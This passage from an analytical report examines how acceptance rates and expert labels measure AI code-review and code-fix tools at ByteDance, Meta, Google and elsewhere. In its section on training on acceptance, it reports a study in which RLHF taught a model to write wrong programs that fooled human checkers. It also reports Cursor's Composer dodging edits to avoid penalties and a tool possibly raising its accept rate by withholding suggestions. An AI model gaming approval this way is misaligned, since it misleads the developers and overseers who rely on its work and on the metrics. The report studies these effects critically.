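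Part of the gap arises because developers leave many review comments unaddressed, whether a human or an AI wrote them. The Outdated Rate for ByteDance's human reviewers was between 35% and 46%, so BitsAI-CR's rate was between 58% and 76% of theirs. The measures also differ in that the Outdated Rate covers only Go, while the precision figure seems to cover all five supported languages. In interviews, 4 of 12 expert users said the system worked well for Go but needed to improve for other languages.

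Another part of the gap comes from comments that are correct but unnecessary. For example, BitsAI-CR flagged the bare number 100 in a piece of code. Go coding standards discourage such "magic numbers" (unnamed constants), so a labeller would have to mark the comment correct. The developer gave it a dislike, and Sun and colleagues call it "correct but superfluous".

Objections to magic numbers and strings made up 20.6% of BitsAI-CR's comments, and developers later changed the flagged code in 18.9% of those cases. They did so in 27.6% of cases for possible null-pointer errors, which can crash a program. Of 137 users surveyed, 35 suggested improvements. Seventeen of them complained about correct but unnecessary comments and 15 about incorrect ones, so perfect precision would have addressed fewer than half of the complaints.

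Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller gap. Their experts judged that 60.7% of 150 comments identified a real problem. Developers acted on about 53.6% of suggestions in the benchmark's data from merged pull requests, when each tool is weighted by its share of the 150 comments. In that data, a language model decides whether a later change addressed each suggestion.

But the developers' rate leaves out more than half of the merged pull requests. These had no human activity after the AI review, and the benchmark excludes them because nobody can tell whether the developer rejected the comments or never looked at them. If every comment on those pull requests counted as ignored, the rate would be far lower.

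### Agreement in ranking

Meta tested three models on one benchmark and then used each of them in production. The first was GPT-4o. The other two were versions of the open model Llama that Meta had trained on its own code and then on review comments paired with the patches that addressed them. One version was trained on 2,900 of these pairs and the other on 64,000.

The benchmark consists of 206 further pairs. Senior engineers checked that each comment was clear and called for a code change, and that the developer's patch did what the comment asked. A model scores a match only if its patch produces exactly the same file as the developer's.

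| Model | Exact match on the benchmark | Applied, as a share of actionable comments | Applied, as a share of patches shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.2% | 10.5% | 21.3% |
| Llama, 2,900 examples | 63.1% | 16.1% | 27.6% |
| Llama, 64,000 examples | 68.0% | 19.8% | 28.7% |

The models rank in the same order on all three measures, although the last increase in the final column is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). The paper's introduction gives an acceptance rate of 13% for GPT-4o. The 10.5% here comes from the paper's results table and is for the trial that used the same interface as the later models.

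The two acceptance rates differ because about half of GPT-4o's patches were never shown to developers. Meta uses a language model to pick out actionable comments, meaning those that call for a code change. MetaMateCR writes a patch in response, but shows it to the developer only if it builds and passes the linters and tests, or if the reviewer approves it. The two rates imply that for every 1,000 actionable comments, developers were shown about 495 of GPT-4o's patches and applied 105.

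The same calculation gives about 585 patches shown for the Llama version with fewer examples and 687 for the one with more. Most of the increase from 16.1% to 19.8% therefore came from showing patches for more of the comments. Developers were only slightly more likely to apply a patch they saw. A company that reported only the first rate could easily confuse showing more patches with developers applying a larger share of the patches they saw.

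The evidence for the ranking is fairly weak. The models matched 122, 130 and 140 of the 206 references, and even the difference between the lowest and highest is only borderline significant. Three models would also fall in the same order on both measures by chance one time in six. Meta introduced the models one after another between November 2024 and March 2025 and did not assign developers to them at random, so acceptance may have risen partly because developers were getting used to the tool.

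Engineers vetted the benchmark's reference patches but did not judge the models' patches, so the benchmark score is also not an expert label. A correct patch that gave a variable a different name would count as a failure, so 68.0% probably understates how many of the best model's benchmark patches were correct. But the benchmark contains only clear comments that a developer had already addressed, and comments in production are presumably harder to act on. Accuracy in production could therefore be above or below the benchmark score.

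#### Meta's trial of who sees the patch

Before introducing the Llama models, Meta ran two randomised trials that compared reviews with GPT-4o's patches to reviews without them. In the first, both the code's author and the reviewers could see the patches. Reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at each change because they felt responsible for checking the AI's work. In the second trial, Meta collapsed the patches in the reviewer's view, and the slowdown was no longer statistically significant.

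The reviewers' extra checking made no clear difference to the acceptance rate. Authors applied patches for 10.7% of actionable comments in the first trial and 10.5% in the second. The checking may still have led authors to apply fewer wrong patches and more correct ones without changing the overall rate much. Testing this would require expert labels on the accepted patches from both trials, which Maddila and colleagues do not report.

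#### Rankings of eleven review tools

In the larger set of tools that Zhang and colleagues studied, developers tended to act more often on suggestions from the tools that the experts judged more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 would mean no relationship. Each tool contributed only 6 to 32 of the 150 comments, so the order of tools ranked next to each other is unreliable.

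The expert labels were not fully independent of what developers did, either. The experts saw the whole pull request, including commits made after the AI review, though not the benchmark's record of which comments developers had addressed. They often marked a comment as only partly accurate because a later commit had already fixed the problem. Zhang and colleagues reasonably counted these comments as identifying real problems, but they make up 55 of the 91 comments in that group. A later fix could therefore help a comment count as a success on both measures, which probably inflates the correlation.

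A second comparison avoids this problem. The researchers ran the tools on 50 pull requests in which experts had listed 136 issues, and ranked the tools by the share of their comments that matched a listed issue. The correlation with developers' actions was again 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.94, so the true agreement could be anywhere from slight to almost perfect.

The agreement disappeared when the score gave equal weight to accuracy and coverage, the share of issues a tool found. The correlation was then −0.05. Developers fix the problems they care about, while experts try to list everything they notice, so the two groups differ on what a tool has missed. At least three issues on the experts' list were also wrong or debatable, and in 41 cases the list was missing a concern that several tools had raised independently.

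Most of the researchers work for Martian, the company that runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks. They have published their code, the expert list and a sample of the data, so others can check the results.

Trębacz and colleagues used only telemetry to compare the reviewer's performance on code written by Codex and by humans. Developers at OpenAI changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests that Codex wrote entirely, and after 53% of its comments on pull requests that humans wrote. The researchers take this as a sign that the reviewer works about equally well on both, but acknowledge that the two sets of pull requests may differ. Expert labels for each set would show whether the comments on Codex's code were slightly worse or developers were slightly less inclined to act on them.

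### Agreement over time

ByteDance's 18-week series is the longest test of whether the two measures move together, and for more than half of that time they did not. Labelled precision stayed at about 25% for the first three weeks. The team then organised its checks into a detailed list of review rules and added a second model to filter out bad comments. Precision started at 35.6% under the new design and later peaked at 75.0%. But the Outdated Rate, the telemetry measure, stayed near 15% for the first ten weeks, so anyone with only the telemetry would have concluded that the system was not improving.

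One possible reason is that the Outdated Rate also counts unrelated edits, which bring s and f closer together and make the rate less sensitive to precision. Another is that ByteDance was adding review rules throughout these weeks, which may have produced comments that were correct but mattered less to developers. The published figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

The Outdated Rate rose to about 20% after the team expanded to 73 rules, around the time precision reached 63%. The team began removing weak rules in week 14, and the Outdated Rate rose to 26.7% by week 18.

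The team looked at both measures over 14 days to decide which rules to keep. It aimed for 65% precision and a 25% Outdated Rate, each plus or minus 5 points. When a rule's precision was low, the team collected the mistakes and used them to retrain the model. When precision was high but developers rarely changed the flagged code, the team considered dropping the rule. The policy needed both measures, because a low Outdated Rate does not show whether the model is making mistakes or developers dislike the rule.

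Dropping unpopular rules raises the Outdated Rate even if none of the remaining comments improve. Sun and colleagues report the share of comments and the Outdated Rate for each of 41 categories, which give a weighted average of about 23.5%. Removing every category with a rate below 20% would raise the average to about 27.7%. ByteDance removed individual rules, not whole categories, so this calculation does not reproduce its changes, but dropping rules alone could explain much of the rise from 20% to 26.7%. Developers still benefited because they saw fewer comments they did not want.

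Both of Google's measures rose after a similar change. The raters had noticed patterns among the unhelpful comments, such as requests to add a missing full stop, and Google used their verdicts to help identify 17 best-practice pages that were cited in comments developers could not usefully act on. When Google excluded comments citing those pages, the share of useful comments rose from 60% to 74% by the raters' verdicts and from 54% to 66% by the developers' responses. But Google calculated both increases on past comments, using the same ratings that it had used to help choose the pages, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

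Updates to commercial tools provide a less circular test. Zhang and colleagues searched each tool's daily scores from February to April 2026 for sudden shifts in how developers responded, and found eight. For five, they also had before-and-after results on the 50 pull requests with expert-listed issues. Both scores moved in the same direction all five times, and in four cases the two changes were within 3 points of each other.

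These scores weighted accuracy and coverage equally, like the score that failed to rank the tools. Comparing a tool with its own earlier version probably works better because many of the same kinds of teams use both versions, so differences in how developers respond largely cancel out. This is encouraging for a company tracking one system over time. However, the researchers looked only at updates that had already changed developers' behaviour. The five updates therefore could not have included an improvement that experts would notice but developers did not respond to, like the one in ByteDance's first ten weeks.

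## Tracking accuracy over time

Acceptance rates and labelled accuracy can rise or fall over time even when the accuracy of the fixes hasn't changed, because both also depend on things such as which problems come in, which fixes the system shows and who judges them. Changes in these can also hide a real improvement, as may have happened during ByteDance's first ten weeks of tracking BitsAI-CR.

### How far acceptance moves with accuracy

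During the BitsAI-Fix pilot, labelled accuracy rose from 73.70% to 84.80%. Suppose that true accuracy rose by the same amount, and that developers accepted 40% of the correct fixes and 10% of the wrong ones throughout. (Both rates are invented, because Li and colleagues do not report the real ones.) The identity that links acceptance to accuracy then gives these acceptance rates:

Start: 0.737 × 0.40 + 0.263 × 0.10 = 32.1%

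End: 0.848 × 0.40 + 0.152 × 0.10 = 35.4%

Each additional point of accuracy raises the acceptance rate by s − f, or 0.30 points, so an 11-point gain in accuracy raises it by only 3.3 points. With about 3,200 fixes in each period, which telemetry can easily cover, a team could usually tell a rise of that size from chance. But a slight change in developers' habits could hide it. If developers got busier and accepted 36% of the correct fixes instead of 40%, the acceptance rate would stay at about 32% despite the gain in accuracy.

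Now suppose that accuracy stays at 75% while developers become readier to accept whatever they see:

| | Accuracy (p) | Accept-if-correct (s) | Accept-if-wrong (f) | Acceptance rate (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 75% | 40% | 10% | 32.5% |
| After | 75% | 50% | 25% | 43.8% |

The acceptance rate rises by 11 points, more than three times as much as when the system really improved, but the share of accepted fixes that are wrong also rises, from 8% to 14%.

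### Easier and harder problems

Case mix affects both measures. Suppose that a system handles two kinds of problem, and that the company gradually gives it more of the hard ones:

| | Accuracy on easy problems | Accuracy on hard problems | Share of easy problems | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 90% | 60% | 80% | 84.0% |
| June | 92% | 65% | 50% | 78.5% |

The system got better at both kinds of problem, yet its overall accuracy fell by 5.5 points. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The June system would have scored 86.6% on January's mix of problems.

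When a tool does well, the problems it handles will quite likely get harder. A company may start with simple lint rules and add difficult ones once developers trust the tool, and the tool may clear the easy part of the backlog first. ByteDance's move from a pilot to nearly all its active repositories probably also changed the mix of problems, and its adoption counts cover the periods both before and after that change.

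A change in the mix of agents can have a large effect on the overall merge rate. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 closed pull requests by five coding agents in 489 popular Python projects. The projects merged 77% of the pull requests overall, but 90% of those by OpenAI's Codex and only 38% of those by Devin. Codex wrote almost two-thirds of the total. If it had written one-third, with each agent's merge rate and the relative shares of the other agents unchanged, the overall rate would have been about 66%.

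Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that pull requests for narrow, well-defined tasks were generally merged more often than those for tasks that needed a broad understanding of the project. They divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal periods. Merge rates stayed fairly stable across the four periods, but the differences between types of task shrank in the last one. The overall merge rate can therefore stay stable while the rates for individual types of task change, and readers can't see this if a company publishes only the overall rate.

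### Showing fewer fixes

Withholding doubtful fixes, as Meta's AI judge did, can raise a success rate even if the model hasn't improved. In *Abstain and Validate*, Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this effect by adding two filters to an AI agent that repairs bugs.

In bug abstention, a language model reads the bug report before the agent attempts a repair and estimates the agent's chance of success. The agent skips the bug if the estimate is below 50%.

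Patch validation, which comes next, first discards patches that break the build or existing tests, then those for which the agent's own last test run failed. A language model then reads the bug report and the original code and, without seeing any known fix, writes a specification of what a good fix must do. It compares the patch with this specification and gives a verdict and a confidence score. The filter can let through every patch with a favourable verdict, or only those with the top 25% or 10% of confidence scores.

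The researchers tested patch validation on 198 null-pointer bugs, which make a Java program fail when it uses a reference that points to nothing. The agent had already tried to repair these bugs in a live deployment. Among patches that passed the build and regression tests, the average success rate was 0.38. Requiring a favourable verdict made little difference to that rate. The top-25% cut-off raised it by 8 points, and the top-10% cut-off raised it by 24 points, to 0.62. The agent's patches were the same in every case, so the gain came entirely from the choice of which ones to count.

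The 0.62 combines code owners' acceptance decisions with expert labels from the researchers. If a code owner had reviewed a patch, the owner's decision counted. Otherwise, for example when the system had sent the owner a different patch for the same bug, the researchers inspected it. The deployed system had used patch validation to help choose what owners saw, so a stricter filter may also have kept a larger share of owner-reviewed patches, and part of the gain could then come from a change in who judged the patches.

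A second evaluation avoided this problem by counting a fix as successful if it passed a hidden test that the original code had failed. The agent made 20 attempts to fix each of 174 bugs that people at Google had reported.

| Filter | Bugs remaining | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Abstention only | 39 | 21% |
| Abstention and a favourable verdict | 33 | 29% |
| Abstention and the top 25% of patches | 25 | 35% |
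| Abstention and the top 10% of patches | 12 | 53% |

A company that moved down this table by one row a month would report a nearly fivefold improvement even though its agent had not changed. It would also fix fewer bugs. Cambronero and colleagues randomly selected one patch per bug from those that had passed the hidden test, and the top-10% filter let through only 16% of the selected patches. They accept this loss to save reviewers' time and keep developers' trust.

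Filters also change the mix of problems and mistakes. The bug reports that passed the abstention filter averaged 1,239 characters, against 772 for the others, so the remaining bugs tended to have more detailed descriptions. The wrong patches that pass validation are those that a careful reader could mistake for correct ones. One bug report called for an amount to appear without decimals in a particular situation. The agent removed the decimals everywhere, the model's specification left out the condition, and the patch passed the filter. A developer who skimmed the report could easily make the same mistake, so f may be higher for the remaining wrong fixes than for the full set.

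If engineers label only a sample of the fixes shown to users, a new filter raises both labelled accuracy and the acceptance rate without changing accuracy across all generated fixes. ByteDance's removal of unpopular rules from BitsAI-CR had a similar effect on its telemetry.

### Reviewers who change their habits

The rates s and f depend on the developers as much as on the fixes, and reviewing has changed considerably since coding agents became common. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) compared the work of 669 developers in 103 projects before and after they adopted coding agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same happened among 228 developers in projects with no agent activity, so Awan attributes the shift to wider changes in software development rather than to the agents.

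Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, reached a different conclusion from a related set of GitHub data. They followed 400 people who each reviewed at least 10 agent pull requests over seven months in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of a person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Meanwhile, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, which suggests that the reviewers became more lenient towards agents in particular.

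The studies may disagree because they made different comparisons. Awan compared developers across different projects, while Yu and colleagues compared agent and human code within the same projects but mostly could not follow the same individuals on both. Neither comparison is decisive. In both studies, reviewers approved more over time, and a company's acceptance rate would rise gradually for either reason.

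Reviewers may have approved more code because the code improved. The agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. The researchers think habituation is more likely, mainly because reviewers whose approval rates rose more also tended to cut back their comments more (a correlation of −0.56). However, reviewers usually need fewer comments to approve code than to request changes, so some of that correlation would appear even if everyone were reading as carefully as before.

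A steady acceptance rate can be misleading too. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company for 28 months, until April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The company got there in ten months. By the end, it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, and about 90% of the pull requests carried its label for AI-written code. Reviewing had changed almost beyond recognition:

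| Share of pull requests | Near the start | Near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The merge rate fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, while the company replaced much of the process that gave a merge its meaning. As He and colleagues write, "the gate itself has changed". The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes also fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but does not show whether the code was better or worse at the end than at the start.

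*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found the same tendency in open-source projects that develop AI, where human review generally became rarer as signs of automation increased. For accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the share of pull requests with a human review fell below 30%. The decline was smaller in a fixed set of active repositories, to a median of 40%, so part of the drop came from a change in which repositories were active.

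#### AI agents that review AI code

Some companies now use agents both to write code changes and to review them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a November 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

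This doesn't have to replace human review, and 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it merges. But many of those reviews seem shallow. When asked how well they understand the code, 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. The survey's sponsor is in the business, so the exact percentages may be off, but the answers fit the decline in written comments that He and colleagues measured from records.

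When an agent's approval counts as acceptance, the acceptance rate partly measures how often two models agree. A model that misdiagnosed a bug when writing the fix may well repeat the mistake when reviewing it, which would raise f. The rate can also jump when the company upgrades its reviewing model, even if the model that writes the fixes stays the same. Few companies could notice the damage from a higher f, since only 22% of the respondents in Kerner's report said that their organisations track defects that reach production.

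### Training on acceptance

Reviewers can change without any influence from the company. Training a model on their decisions adds a systematic influence, because it rewards whatever makes reviewers accept more fixes, including things unrelated to correctness.

BitsAI-Fix learned partly by imitating developers' code, and ByteDance measured adoption by diff matching, so the training target and the measure of success were nearly the same. On training samples from the live system, up to 0.7 points of the 1-point reward depended on how closely a patch resembled the developer's version. In the earlier file-reading example, if the model learned to write `readErr`, its fix would count as a match instead of a miss without handling the error any better.

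Li and colleagues say that two months of this training brought the patches closer to how developers write and repair code. This is useful, but it would have raised adoption even if the fixes were no more accurate. The system also feeds accepted fixes back as training examples, so if a developer accepts a wrong fix, the model may learn to produce more like it.

Accuracy measured by expert labels rose during the pilot, which makes it less likely that the model was learning only style, but those labels end before the full rollout.

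The clearest experimental evidence that training a model for approval can lead people to approve more wrong work comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. One experiment used difficult programming problems and a small open model, Deepseek-Coder-7B.

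The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they used a reward based on simple tests instead. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so a program received the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two humans' verdicts.

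Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training. They had 10 minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, although the share that was correct was barely higher. On problems where both versions of the model had failed, the share of wrong programs that the students judged correct (f in the acceptance identity) rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

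The students checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully as the original model's, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass every test a student wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on their tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing all the tests, correctness improved and wrong programs misled people far less often.

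This experiment used one small and now old model, ten student judges, and a reward that only imitated human approval. Its reward resembles BitsAI-Fix's, since two easy tests and a lint scan are both simple checks that a wrong program can pass, but the experiment does not show that BitsAI-Fix learned to mislead anybody.

Commercial coding tools have had milder problems of this kind. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained its Composer model on live user feedback and found that the model had begun to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Composer received no penalty for code it did not write, so it could avoid the risk of a penalty by asking a question instead of making the edit. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. If the company had tracked only the success rate of Composer's edits, the change would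 probably have looked like an improvement.

A similar effect may explain part of the gain in Cursor's autocomplete tool, which suggests code as developers type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that a new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and developers typed about as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Developers still benefited because they had fewer unwanted suggestions to ignore, but the model could have achieved these results just by withholding suggestions they were likely to reject, without making better ones.

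GitHub originally optimised its Copilot autocomplete for the highest possible acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it added other targets, including how many of the accepted characters remain in the code. A lint-fix system could similarly raise its acceptance rate by concentrating on rules with one obvious repair, where developers need the least help.

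### Fixes that are too new to judge

Developers take time to decide on a fix, so the newest acceptance figures are always incomplete. Suppose that developers accept 20% of fixes within a week, 30% within four weeks and 36% within eight weeks, and that these rates never change. A chart drawn today will show 36% for fixes from eight weeks ago, 30% for those from four weeks ago and 20% for last week's. Acceptance will appear to be falling steeply, even though developers treated every batch the same way.

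Among the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, merges typically came much sooner than rejections. A few hours after a batch of such fixes opens, most of the closed ones will have been merged, and the merge rate among closed fixes will fall as the rejections arrive. A company will therefore overestimate the merge rate of its newest fixes if it divides merges by closed pull requests, and underestimate it if it divides by all the pull requests opened.

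Measuring every batch at the same age removes most of this distortion if developers keep deciding at the same speed, but their speed may change. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, probably because queues got longer. A company that counted only approvals within 12 hours could see its acceptance rate fall even while its reviewers approved a larger share of what they read.

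Judging code by reverts and follow-up repairs makes recent code look better than it is, because a fix that merged yesterday has had only a day to fail. He et al. found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change. They warn that merges, reverts and follow-up fixes are short-term measures that can miss defects and hard-to-maintain code.

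Fast growth also lowers the revert rate. Suppose developers always revert 2% of changes, a month after merging them. If the company doubles its output in one month, that month's reverts will come from the previous, smaller batch, so they will equal only about 1% of the new total. Quality will seem to have improved even though developers still revert the same share of each batch.

### When the labels drift

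Expert labels avoid some of these problems, since a company can choose who judges the fixes and give them a random sample. But labelled accuracy follows an identity much like the one for acceptance. If labellers reject a share r of the correct fixes and approve a share g of the wrong ones, then:

Labelled accuracy = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × g

Suppose labellers reject 5% of correct fixes and approve 30% of wrong ones. A true rise in accuracy from 73.7% to 84.8% would appear as a rise from 77.9% to 85.1%, or about 7 points instead of 11. The labels would understate the improvement, though far less than the acceptance rate did in the earlier example.

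Expert labels can also show an improvement that didn't happen. If accuracy stays at 75% but subtler mistakes lead labellers to approve 50% of the wrong fixes instead of 30%, labelled accuracy rises from 78.8% to 83.8%. This is a realistic risk when a company moves to a stronger model, because Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such a model's mistakes may be rarer but harder to catch.

#### New people and new criteria

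Staff turnover can have an effect of the same size. Suppose two engineers would judge the same fixes differently, one calling 85% of them correct and the other 75%. In January the more lenient engineer labels four-fifths of the sample, and labelled accuracy is 83%. By June that engineer has mostly moved to another team and labels only one-fifth, so labelled accuracy falls six points to 77%, even though the system has not changed.

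Labellers can change their criteria over time. One who has seen many patches with unnecessary edits may lose patience and start marking such patches wrong. If ByteDance's engineers became stricter in this way around the time the company restricted the model's edits to the flagged lines, the labels would understate the benefit of that change. The published series cannot show whether this happened, because it does not include repeated judgements of the same fixes.

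#### Why kappa can fall as fixes improve

A team might hope to catch such drift by watching kappa, but kappa also depends on the share of fixes that are correct. Suppose that two engineers always agree on 90% of fixes:

| Share each engineer calls correct | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.61 |

A manager who thinks the fall from 0.80 to 0.61 means the labellers became less careful might rewrite the criteria or replace the labellers. Either step could change the labels and cause the drift the manager was trying to prevent.

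#### How many labels it takes to see a change

With ideal labellers, chance still limits what a monthly sample can detect. To compare two periods with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of labels needed in each period is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real (80% power). The last column below assumes two engineers label each fix, taking three minutes each.

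| Change in accuracy | Labels in each period | Engineers' time in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 73.7% to 84.8% | About 205 | About 20 hours |
| 80% to 85% | About 900 | About 90 hours |
| 80% to 82% | About 6,000 | About 600 hours |

Most companies can label enough fixes to detect a change in accuracy as large as the one in the ByteDance pilot, but they would need someone labelling full-time to detect a two-point change.

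A team that labels 200 fixes a month will miss most monthly improvements and see some that aren't real. If it tests each month against the previous one with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it should expect about one false alarm every 20 months even if the system never changes. If accuracy rises steadily from 74% by two points a month, a comparison with the first month will probably take five or six months to show the improvement.

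## Combining expert labels with telemetry

A company that has both telemetry and expert labels can combine them to estimate the accuracy of all the fixes in its log. It can use telemetry to count the accepted fixes, provided that every fix has had the same amount of time to be accepted. It can then use expert labels to estimate what share of the accepted fixes are correct and, separately, what share of the rest are. The average of those two shares, weighted by the number of fixes in each group, gives the accuracy of the whole log without any assumption about how developers decide which fixes to accept.

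### Labelling accepted and unaccepted fixes

Suppose that a system generates 10,000 fixes in a quarter and developers accept 3,000 of them. Engineers label a random sample from each group, without knowing which group a fix came from. They find that 95% of the accepted fixes and 70% of the unaccepted ones are correct:

Accuracy = 0.30 × 95% + 0.70 × 70% = 77.5%

If the engineers had labelled only accepted fixes, the company would have reported 95% accuracy. That figure is correct for the accepted fixes, but it excludes the 70% of fixes that developers did not accept.

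The same labels show what telemetry alone could not:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2,850 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Not accepted | 4,900 | 2,100 | 7,000 |
| Total | 7,750 | 2,250 | 10,000 |

Developers accepted 2,850 of the 7,750 correct fixes (s = 36.8%) and 150 of the 2,250 wrong ones (f = 6.7%). About 4,900 correct fixes went unused, a problem that a more accurate model would not solve.

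### How much precision telemetry adds

Statisticians call this method stratified sampling. If the groups make up shares W₁ and W₂ of the log, have accuracies p₁ and p₂, and receive n₁ and n₂ labels, the standard error is:

SE = √(W₁² × p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + W₂² × p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

The best split, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to W × √(p(1 − p)). Larger groups get more labels, and so do groups with a more even mix of right and wrong fixes.

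| How the team chooses 400 fixes | Accepted | Not accepted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring telemetry | About 120 | About 280 | 2.1 points |
| In proportion to the groups | 120 | 280 | 2.0 points |
| Best split | 68 | 332 | 1.9 points |
| Equal numbers | 200 | 200 | 2.3 points |

Even the best split saves only about 58 of the 400 labels, because acceptance only weakly predicts correctness here. A fix that nobody accepted still has a 70% chance of being correct.

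In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between human and automatic scores. They compared machine-translation systems using a few human scores and many automatic ones, but the same algebra applies to a single accuracy figure. In the example, the correlation between acceptance and correctness is 0.27, which squares to about 7.5%, or 30 labels out of 400. The best split saves the other 28 by moving labels to the group with more uncertainty.

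The best split also depends on the accuracies the team is trying to measure. If the team assumed that 99% of accepted fixes were correct, it would label only 34 of them. If the true figure were 80%, the standard error would be 2.7 points, compared with 2.2 for a simple random sample.

In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real data. They grouped AI answers by an automatic score and used the scores to decide where human labels would help most. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on the mean squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores for the top group were close to certainty, so that group received 5 labels instead of 25, although people judged only 77% of its answers acceptable. Liu and colleagues recommend starting by allocating labels in proportion to group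 size, which has almost no downside for the ByteDance-style team in this example.

A team may also have good reason to label more accepted fixes than the best split calls for. With 68 labels, the 95% accuracy of accepted fixes has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the engineers would probably see only three or four wrong fixes. With 200 labels, the margin falls to 3 points. A company mainly worried about wrong code entering its products may prefer this, even if the overall figure is slightly less precise.

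### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In a quarter when nobody labels anything, a team might try to work backwards from the acceptance rate. Solving the identity a = p·s + (1 − p)·f for accuracy gives:

p = (a − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. In the example, (0.3000 − 0.0667) / (0.3677 − 0.0667) gives 77.5% again.

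The formula fails when s equals f, because the denominator is zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that a diagnostic test with this property provides no information about how common the disease is. When s and f are close, dividing by their small difference magnifies every error. A one-point error in the acceptance rate becomes a 3.3-point error in estimated accuracy in the example, and would become a 20-point error if s and f were only 5 points apart.

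Errors in s and f matter even more, because a team has to estimate both from labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula that includes these errors. If the team used 400 randomly chosen labels to estimate s and f and then corrected the acceptance rate of a new batch of 10,000 fixes, the standard error would be about 7.5 points. If it instead labelled 400 fixes from the new batch and ignored telemetry, the standard error would be 2.1 points.

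The Rogan–Gladen correction has one advantage when the labels are old. It stays valid when the share of correct answers changes, as long as s and f don't, which is why Lee and colleagues favour it. Suppose accuracy rises to 85% while s and f stay the same, so acceptance rises to 32.3%. A team that reused last quarter's 95% and 70% with the new group sizes would report 78% and miss nearly all the improvement, while Rogan–Gladen would give 85%.

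With developers, s and f may well change. Suppose instead that accuracy stays at 77.5% but reviewers become a little more permissive, so that s rises from 36.8% to 42% and f from 6.7% to 8%. Acceptance rises to 34.4%, and correcting it with last quarter's rates gives an estimated accuracy of 92%. The team therefore has to re-estimate s and f every period, which requires new labels. With those labels, weighting the two groups gives a more precise estimate than the correction does.

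### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a more general way to combine a few expensive labels with many cheap predictions. For code fixes, the predictions could be an AI judge's verdicts:

Estimated accuracy = judge's average over the whole log − judge's average overstatement on the labelled sample

Suppose that a judge calls 80.4% of the 10,000 fixes correct. On the 400 that experts also labelled, the judge's figure is 81% and the experts' is 78%, so the judge overstates accuracy by 3 points and the corrected estimate is 77.4%. The 95% margin of error is:

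Margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (judge − expert) / n + variance of judge / N)

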